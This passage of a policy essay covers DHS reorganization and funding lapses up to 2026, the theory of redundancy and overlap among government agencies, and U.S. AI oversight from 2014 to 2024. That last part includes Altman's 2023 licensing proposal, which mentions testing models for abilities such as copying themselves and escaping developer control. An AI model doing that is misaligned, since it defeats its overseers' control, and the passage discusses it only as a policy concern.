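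CISA is probably the department's best example of a useful reorganization after 2003. Congress gave an existing group of specialists a clearer mandate and a name that outsiders could recognize, without having to combine several hostile agencies. The change was still slow. GAO found in March 2021 that CISA had finished only 37 of the 94 tasks in the last phase of its internal reorganization, which it had planned to complete by the end of 2020. Staff ratings were more encouraging, as CISA rose 52 places in the 2020 rankings and scored 71.7 in 2024, more than six points above DHS as a whole.

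CISA's chemical program shows that a reorganization cannot keep a gap closed without legal powers. Before the merger, there was little federal regulation of security at hazardous chemical plants. Congress later gave DHS the power to regulate it, and the department began doing so in 2007. CISA took over the program, but Congress let the program's legal authority expire in July 2023. CISA still had inspectors who knew the plants, but it could no longer require companies to do anything.

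CISA itself then lost about a third of its roughly 3,400 employees during 2025 through buyouts, resignations and layoffs. President Trump's supporters accused the agency of helping to censor political speech online, and the administration said CISA should return to its core work of defending networks. DHS also reassigned some CISA employees to immigration enforcement. A cybersecurity agency outside DHS could have lost as many people to budget cuts, but the DHS secretary could not have simply reassigned its staff to ICE.

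### The weight of immigration enforcement

Immigration enforcement had always been a large part of DHS, but in 2025 it far outgrew the rest. The department had an annual discretionary budget of about $60 billion, plus extra money for disasters, according to GAO's *Key Areas for DHS Action and Congressional Oversight* (2025). That July, Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which gave DHS more than $150 billion on top of its regular funding, as KPBS's *Congress ends record shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security* (2026) reported. Most of it was for the border and immigration enforcement, including about $45 billion for ICE detention.

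By 2025 immigration enforcement was crowding out the department's other duties, including cybersecurity. Critics of the merger had expected counterterrorism to do this. A secretary with one urgent priority can shift staff and attention to it from across the department, a flexibility the White House had presented as an advantage of the merger.

### Funding lapses

The dispute over immigration also stopped the department's regular funding. In its early years, DHS was one of the first agencies to get its funding from Congress each year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Lapses in DHS Appropriations* (2026), its funding bill has since become one of the hardest to pass. Between the 2010 fiscal year and 2026, Congress passed it as a separate law only twice, both times because disagreements over immigration and the border had kept it out of a larger package.

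When funding lapses, an agency must send home staff whose work is not protected by law. Most DHS employees stay at work because they are in law enforcement or the military, or because their work protects life and property, but many of them are not paid until the lapse ends. In the 34-day lapse that began in December 2018, the department planned to send home only 13 percent of its staff. CISA, however, would stop most activities and send home most of its employees under the plan in force in 2025 and 2026.

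DHS's funding lapses were by far the worst in fiscal year 2026. A government-wide lapse lasted 43 days from October 1, 2025, and another lasted three days at the end of January. The longest, which affected only DHS, began on February 14, after federal agents had shot two people dead in Minneapolis and Democrats in Congress demanded limits on immigration enforcement. Funding resumed for most of the department on April 30, after 76 days, but not until June 10 for ICE and the Border Patrol. From October through April, DHS had no annual funding on 122 of 212 days.

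ICE and the Border Patrol were at the center of the dispute, but the lapse hurt other components more. Both could keep working and paying their agents with money from the 2025 law. CBS News reported that the Coast Guard, the Transportation Security Administration and FEMA suffered most. The administration used some of the 2025 money to pay other staff, but by late April that money was running out. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary, told Fox News that he was "completely out of the slush fund".

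This is the clearest drawback of consolidation in the department's recent history. The Coast Guard and the Transportation Security Administration had both come from the Transportation Department, which had its annual funding by February 14. If they had stayed there, a dispute about ICE would probably not have stopped their employees' pay. The merger made no such difference in October 2025, when every department's annual funding lapsed.

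Congress ended the February lapse by once again funding the components separately. The April law paid for much of DHS but left out immigration enforcement (PBS, *Trump signs Homeland Security funding bill, ending record shutdown*, 2026). Republicans then funded ICE and the Border Patrol for several years through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. This protected the two agencies from another lapse but weakened Congress's ability to demand changes from them each year in return for money.

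### FEMA and a new secretary

FEMA's place in the department was questioned again in 2025. In January, Trump created a council to review the agency, and he later spoke of phasing it out and leaving more disasters to the states. In June, Kristi Noem, then the secretary, required her personal approval for any spending above $100,000. Critics said this rule delayed FEMA's help after floods killed more than 130 people in Texas in July, but Noem denied that it had. An independent FEMA would not have needed a secretary's approval, though a president could impose a similar rule on any agency.

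In September 2025 the House Transportation Committee voted 57 to 3 for a bill to make FEMA an independent agency whose head would report to the president. Moving FEMA out of DHS would keep its duties, while phasing it out would remove many of them. The vote suggests broad dissatisfaction with the existing arrangement. But the committee already had authority over FEMA, and would have shared less of it with the Homeland Security Committee if the agency left DHS.

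Mullin, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, replaced Noem in March 2026. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Markwayne Mullin Is Struggling to Turn DHS Around* (2026), reported that his task was to stabilize the department but that he had brought the administration "its own set of headaches". In November a House committee questioned him about cyber threats and immigration. Scripps News' *Mullin faces lawmakers on cyber threats, immigration enforcement at House hearing* (2026) reports that he also had to defend flying to a college football game while travelers were stuck at airports.

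Oversight by more than 90 committees and subcommittees did not guarantee that Congress could get answers from DHS. On November 4, 2026, the day after the midterm elections, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, wrote to Mullin about what he called the department's "repeated refusal to cooperate" with requests for information (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats 2026). Thompson demanded that DHS preserve its records and answer every outstanding request by December 2, and wrote that the committee would pursue the matter in the new Congress, which meets in January 2027.

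## How overlap, gaps and mergers affect reliability

The White House presented the 2002 merger partly as a way to remove duplication. The American political scientist Martin Landau had argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that duplication can make government more reliable. The paper opens with an emergency landing he experienced as a passenger. Something had gone wrong with the rudder, but the pilot made up for it with other features of the aircraft and later told him that all planes had such safety factors. Engineers call this redundancy, meaning that a system has backups that can do the work of a part that fails.

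The theory came from computing. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann was trying to design a dependable computer from thousands of vacuum tubes that often failed. As Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option*, a study of redundancy in aviation, von Neumann proposed sending the same data to several identical machines and accepting the answer most of them gave, so that the whole system could be more reliable than any machine in it.

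Landau objected to the reformers' ideal of a government in which each task belongs to exactly one office. Every office would then have to work perfectly, because no other office could make up for its mistakes. *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), a post on the defense purchasing blog Acquisition Talk, quotes him as writing that an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. The blog's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) gives an example. The Defense Department was paying over $400 million on average for a rocket launch, and learned that this was too much only when a second company, SpaceX, offered launches for under $100 million.

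### Two agencies watching for the same danger

Jonathan Bendor put Landau's argument into numbers in his 1985 book *Parallel Systems*. His example, which the blog Farnam Street quotes, was a car with two separate brake circuits, either of which can stop it. If each circuit fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred. A third circuit reduces this to one in a thousand.

The same calculation works for agencies. Suppose two agencies look for the same dangers, each misses 10 percent of them, and a warning from either is enough to prevent harm. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. Doubling spending in this way cuts the government's failures by nine tenths without either agency having to improve. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, the legal scholars Freeman and Rossi (2012) imagined that if the main regulator of offshore drilling failed to enforce its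 safety standards, a Coast Guard inspection of the same rig might still find the problem.

But the 1 percent figure holds only if the two agencies make their mistakes independently, meaning that a danger missed by one is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. In practice, some dangers are hard for everyone to see.

### Shared blind spots and gaps

All four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 failed over the Indian Ocean in June 1982. The plane could fly on one engine, and the industry thought a failure of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. Volcanic ash, which nobody had considered, had clogged every engine at once. The engines restarted after the plane lost height, and it landed safely in Jakarta. Downer also describes the Ariane 5 rocket, which had a backup guidance computer on its first flight in 1996. The main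 computer and the backup ran the same software, hit the same error and shut down at almost the same time.

Suppose the two agencies share a blind spot, so neither can recognize 50 of every 1,000 dangers. Each still misses 10 percent of the remaining 950, independently of the other. Both miss 9.5 of those, so together they miss 59.5 of the 1,000, or about 6 percent, which is six times the failure rate without the blind spot. The second agency still helps, since one alone would have missed 14.5 percent. A third would help very little, reducing the rate only to 5.1 percent. A NASA paper, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, gives the general rule that no amount of redundancy can reduce the failure rate below the rate of failures with a common cause.

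Engineers try to avoid common causes by making the backup different from the original. They may give the two designs to separate teams, or use instruments that measure different things, as when an aircraft checks its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. Downer reports experiments in which different designs were safer than identical ones, but less safe than the multiplication predicts. Separate teams with the same training and the same description of the problem tend to arrive at similar designs. Two agencies that hire from the same profession and read the same reports will probably tend to reach similar conclusions too. If one agency depends on the other for its information, it provides almost no second check.

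Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, separate useful overlap from other kinds of duplication in the armed forces. They ask whether the units are identical or different, and whether commanders need everything the units produce or only the best result. During the Cold War, American bombers, submarines and land-based missiles could each have devastated the Soviet Union, and they had different weaknesses. The additional armored divisions that the United States raised in the Second World War were identical, and the army used them all, so they added capacity. Hiring 500 more inspectors also adds to an agency's capacity, but it doesn't provide an independent check on the agency's judgment.

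Blanken and Lepore also give an example of wasteful overlap. In the 1950s the Air Force and the Army each developed a medium-range missile, and a general called the two "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet". Services and companies that want bigger budgets have reason to defend such programs, so the existence of an overlap is not evidence that it is needed.

A gap limits reliability in the same way as a shared blind spot. If 5 percent of dangers fall outside every agency's mandate, the government will miss at least 5 percent, however well the agencies do everything else. The government can correct a blind spot by bringing in people with other skills or information, but to close a gap it needs a law or an order that gives somebody the duty and the power to act.

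Before the 2008 financial crisis, several federal agencies each regulated one part of American finance, with both gaps and overlap. Freeman and Rossi note that one bank or product could have several regulators, while some financial companies that were not banks had none. In 2010 Congress kept most of these agencies and created a council of their heads to watch for risks to the whole system.

### When agencies rely on each other

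People may work less hard when others have the same job, a problem that does not arise with the engines on a plane. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards after September 11 could make American nuclear sites less safe. One reason was that each guard may leave the work to the others, which Sagan called social shirking. Psychologists have found the same behavior among bystanders at an emergency.

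Suppose each of the two agencies relaxes because the other is also watching, and each now misses 30 percent of dangers instead of 10. Together they miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, which is little better than one careful agency at twice the cost. If each missed more than about 32 percent, the pair would do worse than the one careful agency. Even at 30 percent, a danger that only one of them examines is three times as likely to get through as before.

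Sagan's other two reasons were common-mode errors, where one fault defeats every guard, and overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected. His main example of the first was a guard who secretly works for the attackers, a risk that grows slightly with each new guard. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested all three reasons in a computer simulation of a guarded site. Security rose at first as managers hired more guards, then fell before it reached the level they wanted. Managers could not vet the larger force properly, so more infiltrators got in, and the managers responded by hiring even more guards. Shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself, but it left the site more exposed to infiltrators.

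The simulation shows that Sagan's account is consistent, but Ghaffarzadegan chose the equations and had little real security data to check them against. Other specialists were less worried than Sagan. Yellman thought Sagan had overstated the drawbacks of redundancy. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted Sagan's central point that guards affect one another's performance, and added that it applies to almost any decision about how many people to assign to a safety task.

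Government agencies also have aims of their own, which guards in these models mostly lack. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) uses game theory to model a political leader who decides how many agencies should handle a task, and agencies that choose how hard to work and may want a different policy from the leader. Ting found that extra agencies can help a leader whose aims differ from theirs. They help less if even one agency wants roughly what the leader wants, and in that case several agencies may achieve less than one because each leaves the effort to the others. A leader who can take the task away from an agency may not need a second one.

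Overlap may also benefit voters. *How Organizational Capacity Can Improve Electoral Accountability* (Foarta, 2022) presents a model in which giving the same policy to agencies of different ability can make it easier for voters to hold politicians to account. This may be one reason overlapping agencies last so long, as Foarta suggests, but Freeman and Rossi list less flattering ones, such as committees that want a share of any new program for the agencies they oversee.

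### False alarms and vetoes

An agency can err by missing a danger, the only mistake considered so far, or by stopping something harmless, such as a safe product or an innocent traveler. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extended Landau's theory to cover both kinds of error and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA could launch an unsafe shuttle or hold back one that was ready to fly.

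If missed dangers and false alarms both count, the rule for combining the agencies' judgments matters as much as the number of agencies. The table assumes that each agency misses 10 percent of dangerous cases, wrongly objects to 10 percent of safe ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Dangerous cases missed | Safe cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | 10% | 10% |
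| Two agencies, either can block | 1% | 19% |
| Two agencies, both must agree to block | 19% | 1% |
| Three agencies, majority decides | 2.8% | 2.8% |

When either agency can block a case, a safe one gets through only if both approve it, which happens 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The agencies mistakenly block the other 19 percent. Requiring both to agree before blocking a case swaps the rates of blocking safe cases and approving unsafe ones. Von Neumann's majority rule makes both errors less common than they would be with a single agency, but it requires three agencies doing the same work, and agencies with separate legal powers rarely decide by vote.

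The number of safe cases blocked for each danger prevented also depends on how common the dangers are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are dangerous. A single agency misses 10 dangers and blocks 990 safe cases. If either of two agencies can block a case, together they miss only one danger but block 1,881 safe cases. Adding the second agency therefore prevents nine more dangers and blocks 891 more safe cases, or 99 for each additional danger prevented. That trade-off might be worthwhile if the danger is a nuclear accident but not if it is a faulty toaster.

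The more agencies that must permit a project, the more likely a safe one is to be blocked. Freeman and Rossi give the example of a power line across federal land, which may need approval from numerous agencies. If five agencies must approve a project and each independently refuses one safe project in ten, 41 percent of safe projects will fail. Those that succeed still have to satisfy five sets of officials. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied joint projects between government and private companies in China and found that contractors' compliance costs tended to rise with bureaucratic redundancy, though not in a straight line.

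An extra agency can also cause harm directly, for example by leaking a secret. Downer makes this point with an imaginary plane that needs only one working engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten failures is an explosion that destroys the plane. The chance of losing the plane is 2.8 percent with two engines and 3.9 percent with four, because the added risk of an explosion outweighs the reduction in the risk that every engine fails. Boeing used similar reasoning, with very different probabilities, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines than with four.

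### Checks and handoffs

Whether having many agencies in one field gives a government backup depends on how they divide the work. Two agencies that examine the same case back each other up, like a car's two brake circuits. If one agency must pass its work to another, a failure at either one makes the whole process fail. Acquisition Talk gives the example of a process with 100 steps that each succeed 99 percent of the time. The whole process succeeds only about 37 percent of the time.

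Many agencies were involved in the search for the September 11 hijackers, but there was very little redundancy because the search was largely a series of steps that each had to succeed. For an airline to refuse Khalid al-Mihdhar, the CIA had to report his name, the State Department had to list it, the FAA had to copy it and the airline had to check it. If each step had worked 90 percent of the time, the whole sequence would have worked 66 percent of the time. The first step actually failed for nineteen months, and the FAA copied almost no names.

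This distinction helps to predict what a merger will do. If two agencies check the same thing, merging them into one team raises the failure rate in the simple model from 1 percent back to 10, unless the new team is much better than the old ones. If one agency hands work to another, a merger can shorten the chain or at least put one person in charge of it. The border inspectors and detention officers of the old INS depended on such handoffs, which is why separating them in 2003 caused trouble. But a merger does not guarantee better handoffs, since FBI agents failed to pass information to colleagues in their own bureau.

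Two agencies that seem to do the same work may have different powers. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce antitrust laws. According to Freeman and Rossi, Justice can bring criminal cases, while the commission is independent of the executive departments and mostly seeks orders about future conduct. Merging them would save money on staff and offices but might eliminate one of these approaches.

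### Counting the links

The usual argument for a merger is that too many agencies have to talk to one another. Among *n* agencies there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. That is 231 pairs for the 22 agencies merged into DHS, and 17,391 for the 187 bodies on HSRC's 2010 list.

If one agency acts as a hub and the others deal only with it, there are *n* − 1 links, which is 21 for the 22 agencies and 186 for the 187 bodies. A separate coordinator outside the group would add one more link.

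These totals are an upper bound on the number of two-way relationships, and the real number is usually far lower because most pairs of agencies have no need to deal with each other. The animal disease laboratory on Plum Island, for example, had little reason to call the Secret Service. A single meeting of a dozen agencies can also cover 66 pairs at once. In food safety, Freeman and Rossi counted 15 federal agencies, which makes 105 possible pairs, and cited a newspaper report of 71 agreements between agencies. Some agreements probably involved the same pair, so fewer than 71 pairs may have needed one, even in a field known for its fragmentation. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* cites figures showing that the average law involves far fewer agencies, almost three.

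A hub also has drawbacks that the count leaves out. Every message passes through one office, which can become overloaded or misunderstand what it hears, and if it fails there is no other route. Some of the devices that manage backup systems in aircraft have no backup of their own and "just have to work correctly", according to a 1993 report to the FAA quoted by Downer. A merger makes a secretary the hub, but the components still have to deal with one another. Freeman and Rossi cite a 2009 GAO finding that disputes over jurisdiction in drug trafficking investigations continued after DHS opened, which risked duplicating work and even endangering officers.

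### Agencies with many goals

A merger also gives one agency head more goals to pursue. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker who has several tasks, some easier to measure than others. The employer can reward only what it can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a larger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. The employer may therefore do better to weaken the reward or give each task to a different person.

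Agency leaders depend on Congress and the president for money and approval. A border agency can report its arrests every month, but nobody can count the disasters that good planning made less deadly, and poor planning may go unnoticed for years. A secretary responsible for both border enforcement and disaster planning therefore has a reason to favor arrests, even if Congress thinks the two jobs are equally important. The decline of FEMA's disaster planning inside DHS fits this pattern.

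The legal scholar Eric Biber applied the idea to government in 2009, with public lands as his main example. The Forest Service must supply timber and protect wildlife, and it can measure timber sales much more easily. Biber argued that an agency with conflicting goals will tend to neglect secondary goals that are hard to measure. This neglect doesn't require bad intentions, whereas *Crisis Bureaucracy* makes a stronger version of the argument, in which a president uses a merger to weaken duties he dislikes.

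One answer is to give the neglected goal to a separate agency. That agency will take its only job seriously, but the conflict between timber and wildlife remains, and two agencies now have to resolve it. Biber (2012), replying to Freeman and Rossi, described the choice between combining decisions and dividing them as a permanent problem of government. Biber's earlier article had proposed a middle course, in which the main agency keeps the decision and a second agency monitors how it treats the neglected goal. The second agency can have a right to comment or something close to a veto.

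### Coordinating without a merger

Freeman and Rossi accept that some mergers make sense, but they think Congress can rarely carry one out because committees, agencies and interest groups defend the existing arrangement. The president cannot carry out a large reorganization alone. In their view, DHS was possible only because of the national emergency. They prefer to leave most agencies where they are and improve how they work together. Camacho and Glicksman (2020) argue in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* that overlap and coordination are separate choices. Two agencies can share a task without communicating, or work closely together even though their tasks are quite different.

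The mildest tool is a duty to consult. Under pesticide law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" other agencies before it registers a product, which it could probably have done anyway. The Endangered Species Act is much stricter. Before a federal agency takes a major action, it must ask the government's wildlife agencies whether the action is likely to threaten a protected species. The agency can formally reject their advice, but it then risks penalties and defeat in court, so the advice often works like a veto. This is the kind of monitoring Biber had in mind, but like any veto, it can also stop harmless projects.

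Agencies can also sign agreements that divide the work or promise to share information. These are quick to make and need no new law, but courts generally cannot enforce them. Food safety is the clearest example of such agreements failing. The Food and Drug Administration regulates most foods, while the Department of Agriculture regulates meat, poultry and processed eggs. Despite 71 agreements between agencies, GAO concluded in 2008 that the system had inconsistent oversight and ineffective coordination. Nobody was responsible for the safety of food as a whole, and separate agreements could not change that. Congress passed a major food safety law in December 2010 but left the division between the two agencies in place.

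Much coordination between agencies is informal. For 25 years, officials from the EPA, the departments of Energy and Transportation and other agencies met regularly over lunch to exchange advice on common problems. Freeman and Rossi thought the group worked because it was informal and had lasted so long. But informality also makes such groups fragile, because they have no fixed members or duties and outsiders cannot easily tell what they have decided.

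A joint rule binds agencies more tightly. In 2007 the Supreme Court decided that the EPA had the power to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration already regulated fuel economy, and a car that burns less fuel also emits less carbon dioxide, so carmakers could have faced conflicting requirements. Instead, the two agencies wrote their standards together so that a company could meet both with the same fleet. They issued the standards in 2010 for model years 2012 to 2016. Each agency kept its legal powers and contributed its own expertise.

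The two agencies coordinated successfully on the car rule, although two agencies with one closely related task are easier to coordinate than fifteen with many. Freeman was not a detached observer, because she had worked in the White House in 2009 and 2010 on some of the policies the article describes. A joint rule also does not determine how strict the policy will be. In 2020, under a different president, the same two agencies jointly weakened their standards.

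The agencies cooperated partly because of presidential direction, since the White House had brokered the plan with the carmakers and California. A president can set up councils, name a lead agency or have White House staff review draft rules for conflicts. Freeman and Rossi think the president is best placed to make agencies cooperate, because the public blames the president when they do not. But the president has less power over independent commissions, and Clinton's directives on terrorism had shown that an order achieves little if nobody checks whether agencies follow it. Congress can instead require coordination by law, so that it does not depend on one president's attention. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that this can make it less clear who answers for a decision and can weaken the president's control over agencies.

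## 2014 to 2024: AI oversight given to existing agencies

Between 2014 and 2024, Congress passed no general law on how private companies could build or use AI, and it never voted to leave AI to existing agencies. Each agency applied the powers it already had as the technology reached its field. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the FAA and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) all had powers that covered some AI, but the agencies ran into different limits.

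### What three regulators could already do

The FDA regulates medical devices, which the law defines by what their makers intend them to do. Software meant to diagnose disease can therefore count as a device, and a company usually needs the agency's permission before selling a new kind. In April 2018 the FDA allowed the sale of IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. In a study of 900 patients, it had correctly identified about 87 percent of those with more than mild disease.

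The definition also limits what the FDA can oversee. Many people ask general chatbots about their symptoms, but the FDA will usually have no authority over a chatbot that its developer does not market for medical use. In 2016 Congress also excluded some programs that advise doctors, provided the doctor can check the reasons for the advice. *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (Price 2017) argues that even within its field the FDA should not do all the checking, and that developers should disclose information about their algorithms so that hospitals and insurers can evaluate them too. These evaluations would be useful extra checks, but they would not be fully independent if everyone relied on the same disclosures.

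The FAA has stronger powers. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how they apply to air traffic control and to systems on board aircraft. An airliner cannot legally fly until the FAA has certified it, and the agency also licenses pilots and approves their training. Airbus has tested a system that would divert and land a plane by itself if the pilots became incapacitated. The FAA could reject such a system, or require special training for it, without a new law. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, some of the same researchers pointed out that the FAA's duty to set minimum safety standards for aircraft and their equipment applies with or without AI.

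Corrigan and colleagues found more problems with the FAA's procedures than with its legal powers. When approving software, the FAA expects the same input to give the same result every time, and expects engineers to trace each function back to a written requirement. Both are hard with machine learning. The approval process also did not cover the quality of training data. The FAA did not seem to employ the experts it would need to change the process, and it already left some certification work to outside parties that watchdogs said it supervised poorly.

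Aviation is probably a favorable case for relying on existing regulators, since a single agency, the FAA, can keep an unsafe product off the market and has dealt with automation for decades. Even so, two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after Boeing added flight software that made it harder for pilots to take control. Investigators found that Boeing had not given pilots adequate notice or training, both of which the FAA had the legal power to require.

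The FTC has the widest reach of the three because it can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices in most of the economy. In spring 2023, federal agencies promised to use existing consumer and civil rights laws against harmful AI products, as Fortune (2023) reported. That December the FTC accused Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, of using facial recognition that wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

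Rite Aid had used the system from 2012 to 2020, so the settlement came three years after it stopped. The FTC mostly acts after harm has occurred, and it generally cannot fine a company for a first offense under this law. It also has no authority over banks, airlines and most nonprofits.

None of the three agencies could require a developer to test a general-purpose frontier model or get permission before releasing it. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concluded that a strong system for tracking and licensing such models would almost certainly require new legislation. Stretching old laws to cover AI also became riskier in June 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that judges should no longer accept an agency's reading of an unclear law just because it was reasonable.

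### An unfinished inventory

The first Trump administration tried to find out what powers agencies had over AI. A 2019 executive order directed them to review their authority, and 2020 guidance from the White House budget office required them to list any laws that specifically covered AI. The Department of Health and Human Services was one of the few agencies to respond, according to Corrigan and colleagues. It found that many laws on subjects such as civil rights and education could apply to AI without mentioning it.

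Researchers at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) later looked for evidence that more than 200 federal agencies had carried out this and other AI directives. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* describes the results as weak and inconsistent. In June 2024, the Center for American Progress' *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* reported that nobody had yet made a comprehensive survey of agencies' existing powers to regulate AI, so the government was relying on these agencies without knowing where their mandates left gaps.

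### Proposals for a new agency

One of the earliest proposals was *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, by the law professor Ryan Calo (2014). It begins with complaints that Toyota cars were accelerating by themselves. The agency responsible for car safety could not analyze the software, so it asked NASA, which cleared Toyota's electronics in 2011. Calo doubted that regulators could keep relying on NASA's engineers. He also cited Nevada's first law on driverless cars, which the state had to replace because it defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary cars with automatic braking.

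Calo's commission would have been a small group of engineers and lawyers who advised other agencies, legislators and courts. It would have had no enforcement role, because Calo thought it far too early for a general enforcement agency. Calo argued that spreading expertise across several bodies would make less sense as robots became more common, in reply to the objection that the White House science office or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could give the same advice.

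In *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, the libertarian magazine Reason argued that the history of other agencies cast doubt on these good intentions. Calo's own paper partly supported this worry, describing the commission as the kernel of an agency that could eventually regulate and noting that the small Federal Radio Commission of the 1920s had grown into the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

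Andrew Tutt, a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, wanted a regulator with much more power. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), he proposed that the most complex and dangerous algorithms should need federal approval before sale, as new drugs do. The agency would sort algorithms by how predictable and explainable they were and leave most alone. It could also approve a product for limited use, such as a self-driving system for highways only.

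To win approval under one of Tutt's sample standards, a company would have to show with 95 percent confidence that its self-driving car causes fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If the car's true rate were exactly 1.13, its chance of driving *m* hundred million miles without a fatal accident would be about *e*^(−1.13*m*), which falls to 5 percent when *m* is about 2.65. With road tests alone, the company would need about 265 million miles without a fatal accident. Simulations could shorten the test, but the agency would have to decide how far to trust them.

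Tutt opposed leaving algorithms only to sector regulators because the same algorithm might someday drive a car and fly a plane, and two agencies could then treat it differently. Tutt also borrowed an argument that the law professors Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren had made for a consumer finance agency. They found that bank regulators had the authority to protect borrowers but little motivation to use it, while the FTC was motivated but lacked enough authority. Tutt expected safety agencies to be similarly uninterested in algorithms. Tutt's plan would still have allowed other agencies to keep primary control over cars or aircraft, which made it an early version of a layered design.

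Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the FCC, and two co-authors proposed a different kind of agency in 2020. Their Digital Platform Agency would have overseen large technology companies, partly through codes of conduct developed with the industry. They mainly wanted to address the power of companies such as Google and Facebook, but Wheeler later made a similar case for AI.

### Altman's licensing agency and the replies

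The idea of a new agency reached a much larger audience on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Altman wanted an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke licenses. It would test models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping their developers' control, and outside experts would audit the results. Altman said computing power would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a license, but he preferred to decide by what a model could do, such as help create new biological agents. The law firm Pillsbury listed Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency at the hearing.

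Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, and said existing regulators could already act in their own fields. Senator Chris Coons replied that these regulators lacked money and many of the powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed. Senator Mazie Hirono said regulating by use would also be difficult because the same tool could write a joke or help commit election fraud.

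Corrigan and colleagues gave two further arguments for using existing regulators. A new agency would take years to fund and staff, while companies were already installing AI. They also thought it would be easier to teach aviation experts about AI than to teach AI experts about every industry that uses it. The second argument is persuasive for a landing system or a loan formula, but weaker for a frontier model before release, when nobody yet knows all its uses and knowledge of the model itself is scarce.

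In a memo that spring, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, thought a separate agency would build up expertise and catch problems that fell between departments, but would be expensive and might struggle to hire and keep qualified staff (SCSP, 2023). The AI Now Institute, which is critical of large technology companies, warned that approval could become a formality and that the industry might capture the regulator. The free-market R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* treated licensing as part of an "onslaught" of new regulation. OpenAI would have been one of the first companies to need a license, and licenses can protect established companies from new rivals. Altman, however, wanted to exempt startups, researchers and open-source projects working on less capable models.

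Altman and Montgomery disagreed less than they seemed to. Altman told Hirono that the licenses were meant for much more powerful future systems, while Montgomery was mostly talking about uses that already existed. A government could license those future systems and leave existing uses to sector regulators. Congress did neither that year, and the White House acted first.

### Executive Order 14110

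On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which gave existing agencies many AI tasks without moving any of the agencies. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counted 150 requirements in the order and more than 50 federal bodies with the main responsibility for at least one. Offices in the Executive Office of the President had 25 requirements and the Commerce Department had 24. The total depends on how one divides the text into requirements, and GAO (2025) put it at "over 100".

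Stanford HAI found deadlines for 108 of the requirements. Almost all were due within a year, and nearly a fifth within 90 days. The tasks varied widely.

| Body | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | Have a council assess whether transport needs guidance on AI | 30 days |
| Commerce | Make developers of the largest models report on training and safety tests | 90 days |
| Treasury | Report on how banks should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks | 150 days |
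| Energy | Plan tools to test whether models could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats | 270 days |
| Health and Human Services | Write a strategy for regulating AI in drug development | 365 days |
| FTC and other independent regulators | Consider using their powers over AI | None |

The last row reflects a limit on the president's authority. The order's definition of "agency" left out independent regulators, so Biden only "encouraged" them to act. He could instruct the departments that oversee the FDA and the FAA, but the FTC, which had the broadest reach over consumer uses of AI, could ignore him.

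The order relied on existing statutory powers to bind private companies. The Defense Production Act of 1950 was the basis for the reports to Commerce. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Developers had to describe their safety tests and how they protected their models from theft, but they did not have to pass a test or get permission before releasing a model.

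A new White House AI Council coordinated the work. The president's deputy chief of staff for policy chaired it, and its 28 other named members included most of the cabinet. The order left the agencies' legal powers and the budget process unchanged, so the council was in much the same position as Ridge in 2001.

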